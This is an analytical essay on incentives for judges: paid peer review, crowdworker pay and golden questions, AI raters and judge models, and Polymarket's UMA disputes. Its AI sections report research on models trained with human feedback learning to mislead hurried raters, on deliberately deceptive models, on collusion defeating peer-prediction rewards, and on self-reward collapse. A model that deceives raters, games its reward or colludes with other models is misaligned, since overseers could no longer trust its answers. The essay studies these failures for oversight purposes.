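The gift card saved more time than the larger payment at *Critical Care Medicine* did, probably for two reasons. First, referees lost the gift card if they were late, whereas the medical journal paid for completing a review. Second, the medical journal's unpaid reviewers took only 12 days, so payment could not save much time.

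Payment has also made very late reports less common. *Duration and quality of the peer review process* describes an earlier study by Thompson and colleagues, in which the median time to first response was 70 days with payment and 90 without. Only 1% of first responses took more than six months with payment, compared with 16% without. Thompson and colleagues could not compare the quality of the reports.

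### Reviewers under contract

*Biology Open*, a journal published by the Company of Biologists, reports a much larger gain in speed. Its editors recruit reviewers in advance and pay them only for reports that arrive on time and meet a set standard. In a late 2024 pilot, authors received a first decision with reviews in an average of 4.6 working days, about ten times faster than usual, according to *Biology Open 2024*.

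The pilot covered only 20 manuscripts, all handled by two of the journal's ten academic editors. Some reviewers earned a fee per manuscript and others a retainer for reviewing up to three manuscripts a quarter, according to an outside assessment on PREreview, a website for reviews of preprints. EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025) puts the pilot's cost at £50,000 to £60,000. Reviewers received £16,820, or about £840 per manuscript, and most of the rest went on staff and software. Legal fees for the contracts came to £5,815.

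The journal extended the scheme to most new submissions in 2025, with a fee of £220 for each reviewer. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* gives these results for that year:

| | Conventional review | Paid review under contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first decision | 37.7 working days | 5.5 working days |
| Invitations accepted | 23% | 67% |
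| Invitations with no reply | 39% | 13% |
| Accepted invitations that led to a review | 87% | 98% |
| Manuscripts eventually accepted | 61% | 59% |

The two groups of manuscripts differed in ways other than how the journal treated their reviewers. Gorelick (2026) explains in *Biology Open 2025* that a manuscript went through conventional review if no contracted reviewer had the right expertise. Such a manuscript would probably have been slow to review under any system. Manuscripts that came with reviews from a sister journal also stayed outside the scheme. Random assignment would have spread the difficult manuscripts across both groups.

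Results for the whole journal partly avoid this problem because they include papers from both groups. The median time from submission to a reviewed first decision fell from 39 days in 2024 to 8 days in 2025. The mix of papers alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall, so the new system almost certainly made the journal faster.

It is much less clear that the fee caused these results. Contracted reviewers had already agreed to take on this kind of work, which would raise their acceptance rate even without a fee. They also had a very short deadline, and in the economics trial a deadline had more effect than cash. The fee may still have been necessary to persuade people to sign the contract, but the journal has not compared paid and unpaid reviewers under the same terms.

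Gorelick, the journal's editor-in-chief, takes the steady overall acceptance rate of 33% to 35% as evidence that reviewing remained rigorous. But careless reviewers could approve the same share of papers and pick worse ones. Research Information also reports that editors gave fewer low scores to paid reviews than to conventional ones. This comparison is also uncertain, because an editor who gives a paid review a low score may have to withhold the reviewer's fee, and might score generously to avoid that. The publisher has allowed the scheme to continue through 2026.

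### More pay and better pay for online tasks

Researchers can test payment more cheaply on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where thousands of people do short tasks and the researcher often knows the right answer. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts paid people different amounts to put sets of traffic-camera pictures in the order they were taken. People who were paid more per set completed more sets but didn't sort them more accurately. They also put a higher value on their work, so they may not have felt better paid than the others.

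The form of payment mattered more. In a second experiment with word puzzles, Mason and Watts found that paying for each completed puzzle produced better work at lower cost than paying for each word. A worker paid by the word can stop after finding the easy words.

In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen (2011) tested a range of financial and social incentives on workers who answered questions about a website's content. The researchers measured accuracy against answers they already had. Workers were more accurate when the payment scheme also made them think about how others would answer, but most of the other incentives had little effect.

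*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), by Chien-Ju Ho and three co-authors, helps to explain why bonuses for accuracy work on some tasks and fail on others. Bonuses improved proofreading, where a second look finds more mistakes, but did not help on tasks where trying harder made little difference to the result. To help, bonuses had to be large enough for workers to notice, but the exact standard required to earn one mattered less.

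Ho and his co-authors also found that workers offered a flat fee believed that the employer might refuse to pay for very bad work. Their pay already depended partly on quality, so a bonus could add less incentive. A journal's usual flat fee does not depend on quality if the editor pays for any report that arrives. *Biology Open* can refuse to pay for a poor report, but its editors must be able to recognise one.

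The task owner in these experiments wanted accurate work and had no preferred answer. AI developers usually hope for the same when they hire people to rate answers.

### Bounties for errors

ERROR, a project at the University of Bern, pays reviewers more when they find worse mistakes in a published paper. It is modelled on the "bug bounties" that technology companies pay to hackers who report flaws in their software. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* describes the rules:

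- A reviewer earns up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper.
- The reviewer also earns a bonus for any errors found, with graver errors earning more, up to a maximum of 2,500 francs.
- The paper's authors earn 250 francs for answering questions and sharing their data.
- The authors earn another 250 francs if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

The reviewer therefore earns more by finding errors, while the authors earn more if the report is clean. A reviewer can gain much more from a grave error than the authors can from a clean report, but the authors' reputations are also at stake, which gives them a stronger reason than 250 francs to challenge a false accusation.

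Becker and Stigler's inspector, who received part of the fine, had a similar reason to look hard for violations. The danger comes from letting the inspector also decide whether a violation occurred. ERROR separates these jobs. According to the University of Bern's *ERROR*, the project chooses the papers, finds the reviewers and decides how serious each reported error is. The project still has some interest in the result, because it hopes to persuade research funders that checking for errors is worth the money.

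ERROR also limits exaggeration by looking mainly for mistakes that someone else can confirm, such as faulty code, a wrongly copied number or a citation that does not support the claim. A reviewer who invents such a mistake is likely to be caught. A bonus for finding weaknesses in a paper's argument would be much easier to abuse, because experts often disagree about what counts as a weakness.

Paying reviewers extra for finding grave errors could offset the risk of reporting them. Nature reports that many suitable reviewers are doctoral students or recent graduates, who could damage their careers by criticising senior colleagues. Serious errors are the riskiest to report, so under a flat fee these reviewers would still have a reason to play them down.

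The first review examined a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reports that the reviewer, Russell Poldrack, found only minor mistakes that did not affect the results, even though he would have earned more for finding serious ones. This is only mild evidence that the bounty doesn't lead reviewers to exaggerate, because Poldrack is a professor at Stanford and probably cared far more about his reputation than the bonus.

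The case also shows how much a paid search can miss. Poldrack checked a tenth of the studies that Wessel had reviewed for the paper. Wessel's trainees then checked all of them, found further mistakes and made some new ones. Wessel calculated that everyone had probably still missed an error. The Transmitter reports the probability as 52%, while Nature reports it as 96%.

By July 2025, ERROR had published four complete reviews out of about 100 planned over four years, according to its co-founder Malte Elson in *The ERROR project*, on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. One review found a major error that affected a core conclusion of the paper, which ERROR (2025) identifies as a 2018 study linking police killings to regional racial bias. ERROR recommended a correction, and the study's authors publicly accepted the criticism as useful.

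Finding one major error in four papers is weak evidence of how common such errors are. ERROR reviews a paper only if its authors consent, partly because it needs their data. When Nature reported on the project in August 2024, authors had agreed for only 17 of the 134 selected papers. Authors who doubt their own work may be less willing to take part, which would make serious errors look rarer than they are. Reviewers' bonuses could instead make such errors look more common.

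Bounties can also tempt people to create the thing they are paid to find. A reader of Gelman's blog suggested that an author could plant a mistake and split the bounty with a friend who reported it. ERROR's organisers replied that authors can't nominate their own papers or choose the reviewer. The author would also have to wait for the paper to become influential and then accept public embarrassment in return for a share of a few thousand francs.

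Ruben Arslan, another of the project's founders, pays bounties for mistakes in his own work. His *Bug Bounty Program* offers from €10 for a coding error that changes a number in a supplement to €400 for one that changes the main conclusion in the abstract. This is party-paid reviewing, but reviewers earn money by finding fault with the payer's work.

### Money and goodwill

Richard Titmuss argued in a 1971 book on blood donation that payment can drive out the wish to help. Chetty and colleagues explain how this could happen in peer review. If referees work partly to have editors recognise their service to the profession, a fee makes that service look like ordinary paid work, so the referees may put in less effort.

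Their own trial gives this idea little support. Cash made referees more likely to accept an invitation. The journal withdrew the cash in May 2011 but kept the four-week deadline for nearly six months. During that time, referees who had been eligible for payment were no slower than those who had the same deadline but had never been eligible. The payments also had no detectable effect on referees' speed or willingness to review for other journals owned by the same publisher. However, these referees had been offered gift cards for little more than a year, and most journals still expected them to work for free. If payment became normal everywhere, unpaid requests might seem more insulting.

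Some emails to the journal suggest that other policies can also reduce goodwill. A referee in the unpaid control group declined an invitation and complained about being asked to work for free. Another referee withdrew after learning that the journal would publish referees' review times, and said the report would have arrived on time under a different policy. Publishing review times was the only incentive that clearly made referees less likely to accept invitations.

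Bravo, Squazzoni and Takács reached the opposite conclusion about payment in a laboratory study, *Does incentive provision increase the quality of peer review?* They modelled reviewing as a game about investment and trust, and found that paying the players who acted as referees lowered the quality of their judgements. A fee may do less damage at a journal, where referees have motives that the game leaves out, such as interest in the subject and the hope of impressing an editor who may later handle their own papers.

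The laboratory result is still a reason for caution, because journals have only coarse measures of quality. The trial at *Critical Care Medicine* could have missed a small decline, and the shorter reports at the economics journal might be a sign of one. If payment harms the quality of journal reviews, the effect is probably modest at the sums tried so far.

Most people on Mechanical Turk expect to be paid, so paying them risks less goodwill. Mason and Watts found that higher pay neither improved nor reduced accuracy.

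A very small payment may be a nuisance. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Credit for peer review* (2018) reports that the Company of Biologists once paid reviewers $25 and stopped at their request, because the money wasn't worth the paperwork. The economics journal avoided this problem by emailing its $100 gift cards within a day, with no forms to fill in.

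## Tests with paid AI raters and AI models rewarded as judges

AI developers buy judgements in bulk. In a typical task, a rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer trains a reward model on these choices, then uses it to score far more answers than people could read. Developers also use ratings to test finished models. In ratings used for training, careless work is usually a bigger risk than loyalty to a client.

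### Wages, test items and agreement

*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), a benchmark for conversations about mental health, paid $6,528 for 163 hours of rating, or about $40 an hour. The reviewers made 4,924 judgements in that time, at about two minutes and $1.33 each. They had first rated the same ten examples so that the researchers could compare them with each other and with a consensus panel. Training and calibration raised the total cost to almost $2 a rating.

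Ordinary crowd workers cost much less. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) gave 230 people a qualifying test, paid them an average of £9.58 an hour whether or not they passed, and hired 45 of them at £10.70 an hour. A qualifying test shows what people can do when they know they are being tested, but they may take less care once they have the job.

An hourly wage gives raters no reason to rush or to concentrate. On crowdsourcing sites, however, what is described as an hourly wage is often a fixed price per task. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) set its price from an estimate of how long the work would take, and raised it if people took longer, so that they would earn $12 an hour. With a fixed price, fast workers still earn more per hour than slow ones.

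Payers hide test items with known answers among the ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) ties a rater's bonus to their answers on these items, which should have a nearly certain answer and look like the rest. Raters who can recognise the test items could work carefully on those and guess the others.

Suppose careful work takes extra effort that a rater values at 30 cents per item, and raises the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 90%. If one item in twenty is a test, the bonus for each correct test answer must be at least 0.30 / (0.05 × 0.2), or $30. But items with nearly certain answers are also easy, so care improves accuracy less on them. If a hasty rater gets 90% of the test items right and a careful one gets 95%, the bonus must rise to $120. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* chose four test quotations on which earlier raters had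 strongly agreed. In one, the speaker describes welcoming a $100 payment for getting vaccinated, and the correct label is "support incentives". A rater who skimmed every quotation would probably pass the test.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that expert checks also work poorly when raters judge which answer people prefer, because a mismatch with the expert may only reflect different tastes. Checking raters against each other rewards them for predicting the majority, as in the earlier matching example. Checking each rater for self-consistency avoids that problem, but when Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

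### Fast work and thin checking

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers asked people whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers had to discard the answers of 23 of their 41 crowd workers but still had to pay all 41, which raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were right more often than crowd workers who called themselves experts in English (80.8% against 68.5%), though the student group was small enough that chance could explain the difference.

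Speed can be a misleading sign of carelessness in raters. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of 450-word stories. Their median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The fastest was a professional reader who kept a steady pace throughout, so the researchers did not take the speed as a sign of rushing. Still, finishing a pair in 108 seconds means reading 500 words a minute, even if the ratings took no time.

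*Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who checked an AI system's suggestions. Correct and incorrect answers took the same average time, 55 seconds. But people who spent longer on the whole task were more accurate and missed fewer of the AI's errors, though they also made more unnecessary corrections.

The same experiment offered some people a bonus for finishing in the top 10%, with no apparent effect. The researchers suggest that the task may have been so hard that people were already doing their best, that the bonus may have been too small, or that few people thought they could win it. Any contest with few winners has this last problem, so the result is weak evidence about a bonus that every careful rater could earn.

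AI suggestions can also pull raters towards an expected answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a trial with 410 people, raters who saw a model's suggested labels shifted their answers towards those labels and worked no faster. If a developer then used the raters' labels to test the same model, the model would look more accurate than it was.

A model can also learn to exploit hurried raters. An early test, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. After training on human preferences, the model was no better at the tasks but more convincing. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems. These raters had no stake in either verdict, and nobody had offered them a bribe. Training had rewarded the model for approval, which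 was easier to get than a correct answer.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater paid per item can save time by letting a chatbot do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated from keystroke records and a text classifier that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used language models for a summarising task.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had paid crowd workers for written answers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by a chatbot. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer ones miss some cases. These figures count researchers who noticed the problem, so they don't measure how many workers cheat. Nine respondents admitted using AI to answer parts of the survey.

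Most of the 44 had expected chatbot use. Many had posted warnings or added attention checks, and some had disabled copying and pasting. When they suspected a worker of using a chatbot, 39% rejected the work, 16% withheld payment and 30% took no action. Nobody can yet reliably tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote a short text, so these penalties may leave an honest worker with a bland style unpaid.

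Paying for accuracy does not discourage people from handing their work to a chatbot if the chatbot is accurate. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 AI models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and decoding letters. At 25 cents per correct answer, a participant who handed the work to any of these models would have made a profit, averaging between $2.66 and $3.92 for twenty attempts at a task after the cost of the model. Most models did badly at Sudoku and at counting zeros in a grid, but a participant who chose the best model for each task would have got 93% right.

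These tasks have correct answers. When a developer instead wants to know what people prefer, a chatbot's choice is useless even if it seems sensible. Chatbot use is also harder to detect in this case, because a rater who only clicks "A" or "B" leaves no writing style to examine.

Comparing raters with each other makes matters worse if several use the same chatbot, because they will agree without reading anything, much like the reviewers who condemned every item that had a long description. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) first collect a chatbot's labels, then reward raters only for agreement that those labels do not explain. Two raters who both copied the chatbot would earn nothing for matching, but two who both noticed something it missed would be rewarded. The method identified careless raters in real crowdsourcing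 data, but the payer needs labels from a chatbot like the ones the raters use.

### Judge models and their training

Developers can avoid these problems by replacing raters with a *judge model*, an AI model that grades the output of AI systems. In *TaP* (2025), which compared ratings of answers to 300 prompts, judge models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, compared with almost 80% for people.

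Agreement among judge models is weak evidence that they are right, because developers train many of them on similar data. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three people judged whether facts about a user were relevant to the user's request. They rated about 20% of 3,973 fact-request pairs as relevant, whereas judge models rated 40–60% as relevant. A panel of these models could agree that hundreds of facts are relevant when people would reject them.

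Training a judge model with reinforcement learning resembles paying for verdicts. A formula scores each verdict, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring verdicts become more common. As with a wage, the result depends on which behaviour is rewarded, even if the model has no desire for the score. If the formula rewards agreement with human ratings, the model will also learn the raters' shortcuts, because it scores well for approving a wrong answer that fooled a hurried rater.

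### Models paid to agree with themselves

Some developers want to train models on problems that nobody has solved, so they have no correct answers to reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded agreement instead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each mathematics problem 32 times. Every answer that matched the most common one received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0.

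This worked surprisingly well at first. At its peak, accuracy on separate competition problems had roughly doubled. With two of the three sets of training problems, the model did about as well as one trained on the correct answers. With the third and hardest set, DAPO, its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving gradually over the same period.

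The reward jumped as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write essentially random text, followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This is the uninformative equilibrium from the matching example, in which reviewers call everything sound and collect full pay. Those reviewers had to guess what their colleagues would do, but all 32 answers here came from one model, so a single change to that model changed them all.

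The reward can also fail on individual problems. Suppose the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. The wrong answer will usually win the vote and earn the reward, so training makes it even more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives a model towards the answer it was already most likely to give, right or wrong. The early gains therefore depend on the model's most common answer being right often enough.

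Later work has found similar failures. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a collapsed model's reasoning stayed largely orderly, but the model put the same kind of wrong, self-consistent answer in the box that the scoring program read. Its performance on programming and general knowledge hardly changed, so tests in those subjects would have missed the problem. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) cites other studies in which models settled on trivial answers or on their initial majority answer.

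Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

- *Stop early.* They checked the model against correct answers to 1% of the DAPO problems and stopped when its accuracy peaked. This is a small back-check, and it preserved most of the gains.
- *Fix the votes in advance.* They took the majority answers from the original model and never updated them. The model could then no longer change the target by changing its own answers. Training was much more stable and the results were about as good.
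- *Use easier problems.* Training on the easiest third of the DAPO problems kept accuracy rising through three passes over the data. One way of choosing them relied only on how often the model agreed with itself, so it needed no correct answers.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes newer safeguards. One detects when correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes established. Another also requires agreement across differently worded versions of a question. The survey concludes that these safeguards reduce the problem but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

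Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule deducts for agreement between answers to different problems, so in principle it would remove the reward for giving one answer to everything. It would not stop a model from settling on a different wrong answer to each problem, because those answers would match only within the same problem, where the rule rewards agreement.

### Peer prediction between models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, reward a model when its answer helps to predict what other models wrote. Several "participant" models answer the same question. A separate "expert" model, which can be much weaker, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another's. The second participant earns

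log(probability after) − log(probability before)

If the expert raises its estimate from 10% to 30%, the participant earns 1.10 (using natural logarithms), and if the estimate falls from 10% to 5% instead, the participant loses 0.69. The payer repeats this for every pair of participants and doesn't need to know the correct answer.

Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The questions came from a set of about 37,000 on subjects from mathematics to law. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. The same small model worked less well as an ordinary judge, and so did a 7-billion-parameter model.

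Peer prediction also did well at telling honest models from deceptive ones. Ordinary judge models did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues explain that an expert that cannot solve a problem relies more on what it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and gets a lower score. Small experts also performed well against the misleading model trained by Wen and colleagues, which had learned to deceive through ordinary training on human ratings, without being instructed to.

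The results are much less reliable on single questions. When Qiu and colleagues paired an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the models. This share did not rise steadily as the expert became relatively weaker. A payer would need to test possible experts on questions with known answers before trusting one.

The link between scores and accuracy also depended on the subject. Across mathematics topics, average scores rose closely with accuracy (a correlation of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match). The correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where less accurate models tended to score higher. This is discouraging for AI oversight, where many disputed verdicts are more like humanities questions than mathematics questions.

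The proof that honesty earns more than deception assumes that participants do not collude. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deception earned less than honesty when one participant deceived, but more when two or three did. With a much smaller expert, honesty still earned more when two participants deceived, though results were mixed when three did. Copies of one model can easily share a fault, as the self-agreement experiments showed, so a developer cannot assume that most participants will be honest.

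### Promising a model money

Some users promise money in their prompts, hoping for a better answer. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School report, tested promises of $1,000 and a trillion dollars on five models. Each model answered 198 graduate-level science questions and 100 engineering questions 25 times under each prompt. Neither promise had a meaningful overall effect. Changing the prompt could raise or lower accuracy on a single question by about 35 percentage points, but nobody could predict which questions would benefit. Someone who tried promising money on a few questions might therefore easily conclude that it worked.

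Belotti and colleagues repeated the test on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Average accuracy was 68.6% when the models were promised 50 cents per correct answer, 68.1% when they were told there was no pay, and 68.5% when the prompt did not mention money. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), promising money to a small model, Mistral 7B, raised its rating of its own motivation from 81 to 85 but slightly lowered its performance.

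Money may be the wrong reward for a model. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. Each model's choices were consistent enough to rank the outcomes. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. Three judge models compared pairs of entries without seeing the outcomes attached to them.

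| Prompts compared | How often the first prompt's entry won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make a strong effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class", against "you are skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could detect a difference. The effort instruction also produced longer entries, which the judges tended to favour, so part of its gain may be due to length.

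Belotti and colleagues explain their result by arguing that a model has no effort to adjust, because its design fixes how it processes each prompt. Zhou and Ackerman's results show that this explanation is too simple, since a plain instruction did change the quality of the work.

A better explanation is that a tip in a prompt is not an economic incentive. An incentive makes what an agent receives depend on what it does. In these tests nobody paid, and the model could not have received or spent the money, so the consequences for it were the same whether its answer was good or bad. The promise could affect the answer only as text in the prompt, through what the model had learned to write after similar text. A training reward does depend on the answer, and it changes how the model behaves afterwards, whether or not anyone mentions it in the prompt.

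These tests gave models puzzles and writing tasks. None promised a judge model something in return for a particular verdict, which would be the closest equivalent of a bribe. Such a promise is worth testing because the harmful causes in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment changed the models' work even though nothing real was at stake.

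## Token-voting oracles in use: Polymarket disputes and UMA

Unlike the models in those tests, people who settle disputed bets on the website Polymarket often stand to gain from a particular verdict, because nothing stops them from betting on the questions they settle.

Polymarket lets people trade shares in the answer to a question, such as whether a company will sell an asset by a certain date. Each share is a "Yes" or a "No", and pays $1 if that answer turns out to be correct. Polymarket's own staff used to resolve disputes, but in early 2022, when it reached a settlement with the US derivatives regulator, it began handing them to UMA, a blockchain oracle whose token holders vote on disputed facts. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation of May 2026, republished by Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, the change strengthened Polymarket's argument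 that it was an offshore platform outside US regulation.

### From a deposit to a vote

Every question comes with written rules that name the evidence to use, a deadline and what to do in awkward cases. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed from blockchain records how an answer becomes final, and Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, give the usual deposit:

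1. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, usually $750.
2. Anyone who disagrees can challenge the answer within a set time by putting down the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands.
3. A first challenge normally cancels the proposal, and someone has to propose an answer again.
4. A second challenge sends the question to UMA's token holders. They submit sealed votes and then reveal them, over 48 to 96 hours.
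5. Polymarket's contract pays out on the winning answer. Voters can choose yes, no, an even split if the answer is unknown, or "too early", which keeps the market open.

An answer needs 65% of the staked tokens to win, and stakers who vote for another answer or don't vote lose 0.1% of their stake.

The challenge period ranges from two hours to two days, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). In Nechepurenko's records, a new proposal typically arrived between 5 and 48 minutes after a first challenge, depending on the version of Polymarket's software. A second challenge typically added about three or four days. Trading continues throughout, so people can bet on how the vote will go.

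Very few Polymarket questions reach a vote. Polymarket told Barron's that only 0.21% of its markets had triggered one in the previous 12 months (Devor, 2026, *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*). Nechepurenko counts 1,604 challenges among 159,447 proposals up to November 2025, or about 1%. But both votes and disputes are rising. UMA held 354 votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. The Journal reported that more than 1,150 bets had triggered disputes by May 2026, already more than in all of 2025. Some of the largest markets have also ended in disputes, so the share of markets is a poor guide to the share of money involved.

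Liu and colleagues collected 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 and found that 54% ended in "too early", 25% in yes, 19% in no and 2% in unknown. A "too early" verdict means that someone proposed an answer before the rules allowed one, which may be a mistake or an attempt to get the answer accepted unnoticed. The number of votes is hard to reconcile with Nechepurenko's much smaller number of challenges, since a vote normally requires two challenges. Liu and colleagues' records run six months longer and may include questions from UMA's other customers.

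### A small penalty beside a large bet

Polymarket says the penalty for incorrect votes gives voters a strong reason to be honest, whatever bets they hold. The strength of that incentive depends on how the penalty compares with the bet. At UMA's May 2026 price of about 51 cents per token, a voter with 100,000 tokens had a stake of about $51,000 and would lose about $51 by voting with the minority.

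Suppose the voter also owns "No" shares that will pay $10,000 if "No" wins, but she thinks the right answer is "Yes". Voting "No" is profitable on average if it raises the chance of a "No" verdict by more than about half a percentage point. If "No" wins, the people who voted "Yes" are penalized and she is not. An outsider could try to bribe voters, as in the P + epsilon attack, but a bettor who owns tokens can vote for her own bet without bribing anyone.

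The risk of a fall in the token's price is probably a stronger deterrent. If a bad verdict drove away customers and the price fell by 10%, this voter would lose $5,100, and someone with two million tokens would lose $102,000. But the token had already fallen 98% from its 2021 peak, and all UMA tokens were worth only about $46 million in total.

Liu and colleagues tested how well the stake protects each of 3,029 challenged markets. They compared the total value of outstanding bets, which they treated as the most an attacker could gain, with the value of 65% of the staked tokens. The possible gain was larger in 24 markets. The comparison overstates what most attackers could gain, because they could rarely buy every share on the losing side. But it also overstates the cost of an attack, because a successful attacker keeps the tokens and loses only the drop in their value.

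The deposits are small too. A trader who will lose $20,000 if a proposed answer stands has reason to risk $750 on a challenge with only a 4% chance of success. The deposit discourages frivolous challenges in small markets but can do little to deter them where people have bet large sums.

### Voters with bets of their own

The Journal linked at least 60% of UMA voters active in the past year to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result.

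Devor took a random sample of 50 markets that UMA votes had settled over a four-month period. In 36 of them (72%), at least one voter had an active bet on the question, and all such voters voted in line with their bets. Given the small sample, the true share is probably between 58% and 83%, still far above the Journal's figure. The two investigations covered different periods and may have matched wallets to accounts differently. Both could have missed conflicts, because a voter can hold tokens in one wallet and bet from another that nobody has linked to it.

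A few wallets also hold much of the voting power. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, reports that the top five wallets controlled 45.6% of votes and the top 13 more than 65%, enough to decide any question. The Journal found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes. However, these figures don't show how many people hold that power, because one person can own several wallets and a single wallet can be used to vote for many people. UMA.rocks, which accounted for 8% of votes in recent disputes, pools its customers' tokens and lets a committee decide how to vote with them.

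Large holders can sway a vote without colluding. Small voters lose tokens if they vote with the minority, so they have a reason to follow the large holders. UMA seals the votes to prevent this, but voters debate the questions publicly on the chat service Discord, where anyone can announce in advance how they will vote.

Devor describes one such announcement, in a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. On 29 March, a voter with roughly 10% of the vote announced a "Yes", and the market's estimate of the chance of a "Yes" rose as high as 96.5% without any fresh news. A large voter could profit whatever the final verdict by buying shares before such an announcement and selling them afterwards. But an honest voter who wanted to persuade others would also announce a view.

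### What a matching vote and bet can prove

The match between votes and bets in Devor's sample is grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the bets caused the votes. Someone who reads the rules and concludes that the answer is no may buy "No" shares and vote "No" for the same reason. Researchers addressed a similar problem with the forensic experts described earlier by randomly assigning which side each expert believed had hired them, but nobody has randomly assigned bets to UMA voters.

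Researchers could still use voting records for better tests. They could check whether voters with bets vote differently from voters without them in the same dispute, and whether the difference grows with the size of the bet. Bets placed before the evidence appeared would be especially useful, because the voters' reading of that evidence cannot have influenced them. The many premature proposals would also help, since it is usually easier to show that an answer came too early than to decide what a vague rule means. None of these tests would detect a private bribe or a bet from an unknown account.

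Two voters in the Trump–Xi market held "No" shares and voted "No", but UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that their votes did not affect the outcome. Even if that is true, the two may not have been impartial, and voters with similar conflicts of interest might decide a closer vote. In American courts, a judge's financial temptation can be enough to invalidate a trial, without proof that the judge was biased or that the outcome was affected.

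A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and attributed the complaints to a few traders who had lost money. DL News reported claims that prominent bettors had coordinated to influence outcomes. Two of the accused denied the claims.

One voter, "Scout", defended this conflict of interest, telling the Journal that he routinely bet on disputes while voting on them. UMA.rocks had removed him from its committee over allegations of market manipulation, which he denied. He argued that voters without bets spend "five minutes max" on research, while a bet gives people a reason to find the best answer.

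The official rewards may not pay for careful reading. But a bet pays only if its side wins, so it rewards research mainly when the research helps that side. When bettors on both sides debate, this might bring out all the relevant evidence, much as opposing lawyers do in court. Unlike lawyers, though, the bettors can also vote on the outcome.

### Four disputed verdicts

The clearest apparent error came in March 2025, in a market on whether Ukraine would accept an American mineral deal before April. Traders had exchanged about $7 million of shares. Liu and colleagues say that UMA's voters accepted a disputed proposal to resolve the market as "Yes" even though no qualifying agreement had been reached. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026), a single actor used 25% of the voting power to help settle the question.

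A vague question does not seem to explain this result. The large voter's 25% was well short of 65%, so others must have voted the same way, perhaps because they expected that side to win. If so, the reward for joining the majority did as much damage as the large voter. The vote is not evidence of whether that voter had bet on "Yes".

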